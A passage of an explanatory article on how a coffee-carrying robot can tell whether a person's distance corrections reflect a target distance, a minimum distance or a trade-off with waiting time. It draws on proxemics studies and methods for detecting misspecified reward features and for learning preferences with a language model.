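| Person | Best distance, c = 1 | Best distance, c = 0.5 | Correction at 2.4 m on a direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | "closer" |
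| Trade-off | 1.2 m | 1.8 m | "farther" |
| Threshold | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | none |

On the Sunday, one pass at 1.5 m is enough to identify the trade-off, because the person with the trade-off says "farther" and the other two say "closer". If 80% of corrections are right, one "farther" changes even odds to 4 to 1 in favour of a trade-off, and a second changes them to 16 to 1.

Corrections in the other room distinguish a target from a threshold, unlike changing how much time a detour adds. A small shift away from a direct path adds almost no time, so a correction there reflects only what the person thinks of the distance.

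A change of mind could look like a trade-off if it happened between the working morning and the Sunday. The robot can check by testing again under the original conditions, on the next working morning. The reversal point returns to 1.2 m if the person has a trade-off, but stays at its Sunday value if they have changed their mind.

Many people will have a target and also mind waiting. If their liking is −(d − 1.2)² − c(d − 0.6)², where c sets the penalty for waiting, their best distance is 0.9 m when c is 1 and 1.0 m when c is 0.5. The reversal point moves although they have a target, so movement alone is weak evidence that they have no target. But as the penalty shrinks, their best distance approaches 1.2 m and never exceeds it. Without a target, the best distance keeps growing and reaches 3.0 m, the far end of the range, when c is 0.25. To tell the two cases apart, the robot should therefore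 make the penalty for waiting as small as possible.

It could do this by pausing in the kitchen before a short trip, so that the coffee arrives at the same time whichever path it takes. Driving faster on the longer path would work poorly as a substitute because speed also affects comfort.

### Passing farther away, repeating and asking

Once the wait is the same for every path, the robot can pass much farther away than the presumed target and see whether the person objects. At the rates Welsch and colleagues measured for personal space, being 59 cm too far away is as uncomfortable as being 20 cm too close. If the presumed target is 1.2 m and the person tends to speak up when the robot is 20 cm too close, the robot needs to pass at about 1.8 m or farther to test it. At 1.4 m, the person might not react even if they do have a target.

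Even at 1.8 m, silence is weak evidence that the person doesn't mind the distance, since they may be busy or too polite to complain. The robot can ask, "Was that too far away, or was it fine?"

To rule out noise, the robot can check how the corrections vary with distance. A person with a target says "farther" at all the shorter distances and "closer" at all the longer ones. If someone chose each word by tossing a coin, the chance of one clean switch from "farther" to "closer" across eight passes at different distances would be 7 in 256, or about 3%. A clean switch is therefore strong evidence of a real reversal point, but it does not show what causes the reversal.

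Repeating an old pass can reveal that a person's preference has changed. If they said "farther" at 0.8 m last week and say nothing at 0.8 m today, it probably has. The drawback is that they may dislike the repeated pass.

Asking about the cause is quicker than running any of these trials. To tell a trade-off from a target, the robot can ask, "Would you like more room if the coffee came just as soon?" But the question is hypothetical, and people may not know the answer until they have seen such a pass, so a sensible approach is to ask first and then confirm the answer with a trial.

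### How close people come to robots

Researchers have measured comfortable distances from robots for decades, but most of their experiments look only for the near limit. In *The Influence of Subjects’ Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones* (2005), Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues asked 28 adults to approach a mechanical-looking robot, 1.1 m tall, as closely as was comfortable. The researchers compared the results with the anthropologist Edward Hall's zones for people, in which friends talk at 0.45 to 1.2 m and non-friends at 1.2 to 3.6 m.

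Only 21% stopped in the social zone, the outer of these two zones, and 39% stopped in the inner one. The other 40% went closer than 0.45 m, a distance normally reserved for partners and close friends. When the robot drove towards them instead, 38% let it come to 0.5 m, where its safety system stopped it. Walters and colleagues suggest that these people did not treat the robot as a social being.

The participants also walked as close to the robot as they physically could and then moved back to their "most comfortable distance". This was almost always within 0.25 m of where they had first stopped. Either a target or a minimum distance could produce this agreement. Someone with only a minimum would first stop when they began to feel uncomfortable, and would later back away until the discomfort ended. Nobody rated a robot that was too far away, so the study measured minimum distances. For participants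 who let the robot come to 0.5 m, it gives only an upper limit on the minimum.

Each person keeps a fairly stable distance from a robot, at least within a single visit. Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann (2020), in *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, had 40 people walk up to a small humanoid robot on a raised platform in three consecutive sessions. On average, participants stopped 47.7 cm away. The standard deviation was 11.3 cm across people but only 4.9 cm across one person's three sessions, so the differences between people were not just noise.

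This stability doesn't establish that participants had a target distance. They had to read instructions on the robot's chest, which gave them a reason to come close. Each may have stopped where the text became easy to read. If so, larger print would have moved the stopping point, but the experiment did not vary the print.

Curiosity can also bring people closer. In *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot*, Krenn, Gross and colleagues (2021) told visitors to stay at least an arm's length from a robot arm. Most came much closer, often holding a hand just below the end of the arm to check for a sensor. The study was observational and had no exact measurements, but it is a clear case of people giving up distance for something else they wanted.

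Preferred distances also change as people get used to a robot. *A long-term Human-Robot Proxemic study* (2011) found that participants adapted mostly in the first two sessions, and their preferences then stayed fairly steady for four weeks. Some participants kept a greater distance for short periods, apparently after the robot malfunctioned. A robot should therefore give less weight to corrections from the first two sessions and treat a sudden run of "farther" corrections after a fault as a possible, perhaps temporary, loss of trust.

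### Comfort ratings at longer distances

A study can find a two-sided preference only if people judge distances beyond the one they like best. *SensHRPS* measured comfort while 19 seated people chatted with Ameca, a humanoid robot 1.87 m tall. Average comfort on a ten-point scale was 8.32 at 2.0 m, 7.71 at 1.5 m, 7.74 at 1.0 m and 7.64 at 0.5 m. Distance had a significant effect overall, but no two distances differed significantly. Comfort was highest at the farthest distance tested, so there is no sign that 2.0 m was too far. There is also little sign of a minimum distance below which comfort fell sharply.

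The order of the trials weakens even this result, because every conversation began at 2.0 m and moved inwards. In the corridor experiment by Neggers and colleagues, average comfort was 6.19 on a seven-point scale when the robot passed farther away each time and 5.64 when it passed closer each time. In their fitted curves, comfort reached 90% of its possible rise at 73 cm in the outward sequence but only at 95 cm in the inward one. Neggers and colleagues suggest that people compared each pass with the one before.

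The mug robot would face the same problem. A pass at 0.8 m might seem fine after one at 0.6 m but too close after one at 1.2 m. When the robot tests whether a reversal point has moved, it should approach that point from the same side both times.

Jafari and colleagues offer the best hint of a two-sided preference near a moving robot. For *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 people each walked towards a wheeled robot five times in a hallway 3.2 m wide and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the ratings with several measures of distance:

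| Measure of distance | Shape of the comfort ratings | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance during the encounter | Rises steeply near 0.5 m, then flattens | Yes |
| Sideways distance at the moment of passing | Highest at 0.75–1.0 m | No (p = 0.132) |
| Distance when a collision was closest in time | Highest at 1.0–1.5 m | Yes (p = 0.033) |

The first row looks like a threshold and the others look like targets, although all three come from the same encounters. The significant result in the last row is weaker evidence for a target than it seems, because the test detects any dependence between distance and comfort, not specifically a drop in comfort beyond the peak. The distances also depended on how an operator steered the robot and how the pedestrians walked, so the far passes may have differed from the near ones in other ways. Only a few encounters were in the farthest group for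 sideways distance.

Comfort showed no general trend over the five trials, averaging 3.84 at the start and 3.81 at the end. This doesn't contradict the long-term study, since five short encounters in one day give people much less time to get used to a robot.

### How speed changes the preferred distance

People generally want more room when a robot moves faster. In a second experiment, Neggers and colleagues drove an industrial robot past 21 people at speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 m/s. At higher speeds, the curve of comfort against distance generally became lower and wider, so the robot had to stay farther away to reach the same share of its maximum comfort. These curves level off and have no peak, so the shift is in a minimum distance. Jafari and colleagues also found lower comfort at higher speed, averaging 4.04 at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s.

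Speed itself may have a middle value that people like. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a 2024 review of research on robots that move among people, reports that passing too fast and passing too slowly both caused discomfort in many studies. The second Neggers experiment fits this. The slowest of its four speeds was the most comfortable at 60 cm, but people preferred 0.8 m/s at distances above 80 cm.

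The researchers offer two explanations. Participants often had to wait for the slow robot to finish before the next trial, and they may have found it odd that a robot they had seen move fast was now slow. If the wait was the problem, they were trading comfort for time and had no target speed. The experiment can't settle this, but a repeat in which every trial lasted equally long could.

If a target seems to change with speed, the robot may also be measuring the wrong feature. Of the measures Jafari and colleagues tested, the shortest projected time to a collision was most strongly associated with comfort. Suppose a person walking at 1 m/s wants a robot coming towards them to stay at least one second from a collision. That is 2.4 m if the robot moves at 1.4 m/s and 3.8 m if it moves at 2.8 m/s, so the preference appears to change when it is measured in metres, even though it is constant in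 seconds.

### Detecting corrections that the features cannot explain

An automatic check could warn a robot that its reward has the wrong shape before the person gets tired of correcting it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version, first presented in a 2018 conference paper, that lets a robot arm recognize when a push is about something it has no feature for. For example, a person might turn a cup upright when the robot's only feature is distance from the table.

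The check assumes that people don't push harder than they need to. The robot measures the person's push, u, and computes u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence that it understands the push is

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is a constant for how much people dislike effort. If someone pushes with a strength of 10 when 9 would have been enough, the bracket is 100 − 81 = 19. If 3 would have been enough, it is 91, and the confidence is about a fifth as high. A large wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something else.

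The robot then multiplies the additive weight update by its estimated probability that the known features explain the push, so it makes the full update at a probability of 1 and no update at 0.

Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, the arm ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour than with the ordinary update. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about equally. Participants also reported less unintended learning, although they did not feel that the arm understood the task better.

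This check would miss a target. An outward push from 0.6 m and an inward push from 2.4 m are both efficient ways of changing the distance, so the robot would have high confidence in each. Bobu and colleagues say their main limitation is that each input may fit some setting of the weights even though no single setting fits them all.

For full demonstrations, they used a version that keeps a joint belief about the weights and the confidence and can combine evidence from several inputs. In the mug example, the robot might use it to compare a careful person, whose words fit the true weight 95% of the time, with one who answers at random. The probability of getting one "farther" and then one "closer" is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 from the careful person, whichever sign the weight has, and 0.25 from the random one. After one such pair, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the person is answering at random,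 and after a second pair they are 28 to 1.

The robot has now detected that a weight on distance doesn't fit the corrections, but it attributes the poor fit to the person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish missing features from a wrong model of how people behave. The pattern of the corrections can help, since random answers would rarely switch cleanly from "farther" to "closer" as distance grows. Bobu and colleagues propose moving to a richer set of possible rewards when confidence is low for every setting. For the mug robot, the natural first step would be to add the square of the distance as a feature.

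Another of their experiments shows how a wrong explanation can pass the check. They asked 12 people to demonstrate how to keep a cup away from their own body. The robot had features for movement efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from the person. Some of the movements also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from those with high confidence that distance from the laptop mattered. Similarly, a robot with a feature for waiting time could attribute every "closer" to impatience if all the wide passes it tried were also slow.

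### Checking corrections against each other

Barron and Zhang (2025), in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, examine how each part of a robot's objective responds to a correction. Their planner minimizes a weighted sum of costs, some two-sided, such as the squared difference from a reference speed, and some one-sided, such as a penalty for entering a buffer zone around an obstacle. Each cost gets a consistency score:

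score = a · (−w F∇ℓ)

The vector a is the direction of the correction, w is the cost's weight and ∇ℓ is its gradient, which shows how the cost changes with the robot's controls. F converts changes in the controls into changes in the whole plan. A positive score means the cost alone would move the plan in the direction the person asked for.

In one simulation, a robot slowed to well below its reference speed of 10 m/s, and the correction at step 10 of the plan was "faster". The obstacle cost was zero at that step, but it had by far the most negative score because the robot was slowing for an obstacle almost 40 steps later. When the researchers removed the obstacle cost, the robot sped up. A correction about one feature can therefore be caused by another, even when the other feature's cost is small.

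In the mug example, the plan has only one number, so F is 1. The table gives the scores for a reward with a weight of 1.2 on distance and a squared penalty for the detour. The last column adds the two scores, and a positive total means the reward as a whole fits the correction.

| Correction | Direct path | Distance | Detour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Farther" at 0.9 m | 0.6 m | +1.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
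| "Closer" at 1.5 m | 0.6 m | −1.2 | +1.8 | +0.6 |
| "Closer" at 2.0 m | 2.0 m | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

The trade-off explains both corrections in the first room, so no check could reject it there. In the second room, the robot is on its direct path, so no positive weight on distance makes the total positive. All three totals are positive if the engineer replaces distance with a bowl-shaped feature centered on 1.2 m and gives it a weight above 1.

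Barron and Zhang also search for the weights most consistent with a set of corrections. The search penalizes inconsistency without forbidding it, because the robot's dynamics may make some corrections impossible to follow. It also scores each cost separately, so a remaining penalty doesn't prove that the weights fail to explain the corrections. In the first room, distance opposes "closer" and the detour cost opposes "farther", so both incur a penalty even though together they explain every correction. To find out whether any weights satisfy all the corrections, the robot has to test the total cost, as the methods of Jin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues do.

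The published tests of consistency analysis are simulations in which software generated the corrections from fixed requirements, such as staying within 0.25 m/s of the reference speed. In one simulation, after 22 rounds, the search found weights that needed no further corrections. Real people would also make mistakes, so a robot should look for a repeated conflict before changing a feature's shape.

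### Targets that depend on the situation

Even a bowl-shaped preference will fail the check if the person wants 1.2 m in one situation and 2.0 m in another. Krenn and colleagues describe earlier work in which people let a robot come closer when it was handing them something than when it was talking to them or driving through the room. In the second experiment by Neggers and colleagues, people were less comfortable when the robot overtook them (average rating 4.55) than when it came towards them (5.51).

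A robot can handle such differences by storing a default and a list of exceptions. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, built a system of this kind for assistive robots. The user watches the robot carry out a task under default settings and comments freely. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, combines the comments with the user's medical background and writes down preferences in a fixed form. For someone who has had a stroke and dislikes having the robot at their side, the entry might be:

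- DEFAULT: the standoff distance is medium.
- IF the robot approaches the user's side, THEN the standoff distance is high.
- BECAUSE the user felt uncomfortable when the robot entered their personal space.

The system turns these entries into decision trees of yes-or-no questions, one each for distance, speed and how often the robot announces what it is doing. It generates ten versions, and another language model, GPT-5.1, scores them for logical errors, such as a branch that leads nowhere.

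Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis tried the system using videos of a robot preparing a meal. Commenting took them 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, and a questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds. A full set of paired comparisons would have required 153 choices, but participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. Two experts checked all 42 preferences the language model had written down and found that the trees represented every one correctly. Most participants agreed that the resulting settings suited them.

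The stored reasons could help separate a target from a trade-off. "Closer, because I can't reach the cup" and "closer, because this takes too long" are the same correction, but only the second should stop applying when the person has plenty of time. Shankar and colleagues use the reasons to justify the settings and do not test whether the reasons predict what people want in a new situation. The language model infers part of each reason, so the robot should confirm important reasons with the user.

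The system chooses among low, medium and high, so it doesn't have to specify exactly how far away "medium" is. No participant experienced the final settings on a real robot, so their approval shows that the rules matched their comments, not that the distances were right. A robot could combine the two approaches by storing an interval for the target in each branch of the tree and narrowing it with "farther" and "closer" corrections.

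Each exception requires more corrections, however. Three yes-or-no conditions can create eight situations, which would take 40 corrections at five each. The robot should therefore add an exception only when a conflict persists. If someone gives opposite corrections to a slow and a fast pass at the same distance, the robot can repeat the slow pass. Getting the same correction again suggests that the preference really depends on speed, while a different correction suggests noise or a change of mind.

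A growing list of exceptions to a target can be a sign that the person is actually making a trade-off. If they prefer a smaller distance whenever they are in a hurry and a larger one whenever they have time, a single trade-off between distance and waiting would explain all of these preferences. It would also predict the right distance for a level of hurry that the robot has not yet seen, which a list of separate targets cannot do.

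The therapists who reviewed the settings pointed out that the system does not adapt as a user becomes more comfortable with the robot. If a user asks for a large standoff distance in the first week, the robot keeps it until they comment again, although the long-term study suggests that their preference may change after only a session or two. The robot could occasionally try a slightly closer pass and ask whether the user still needs the old distance.
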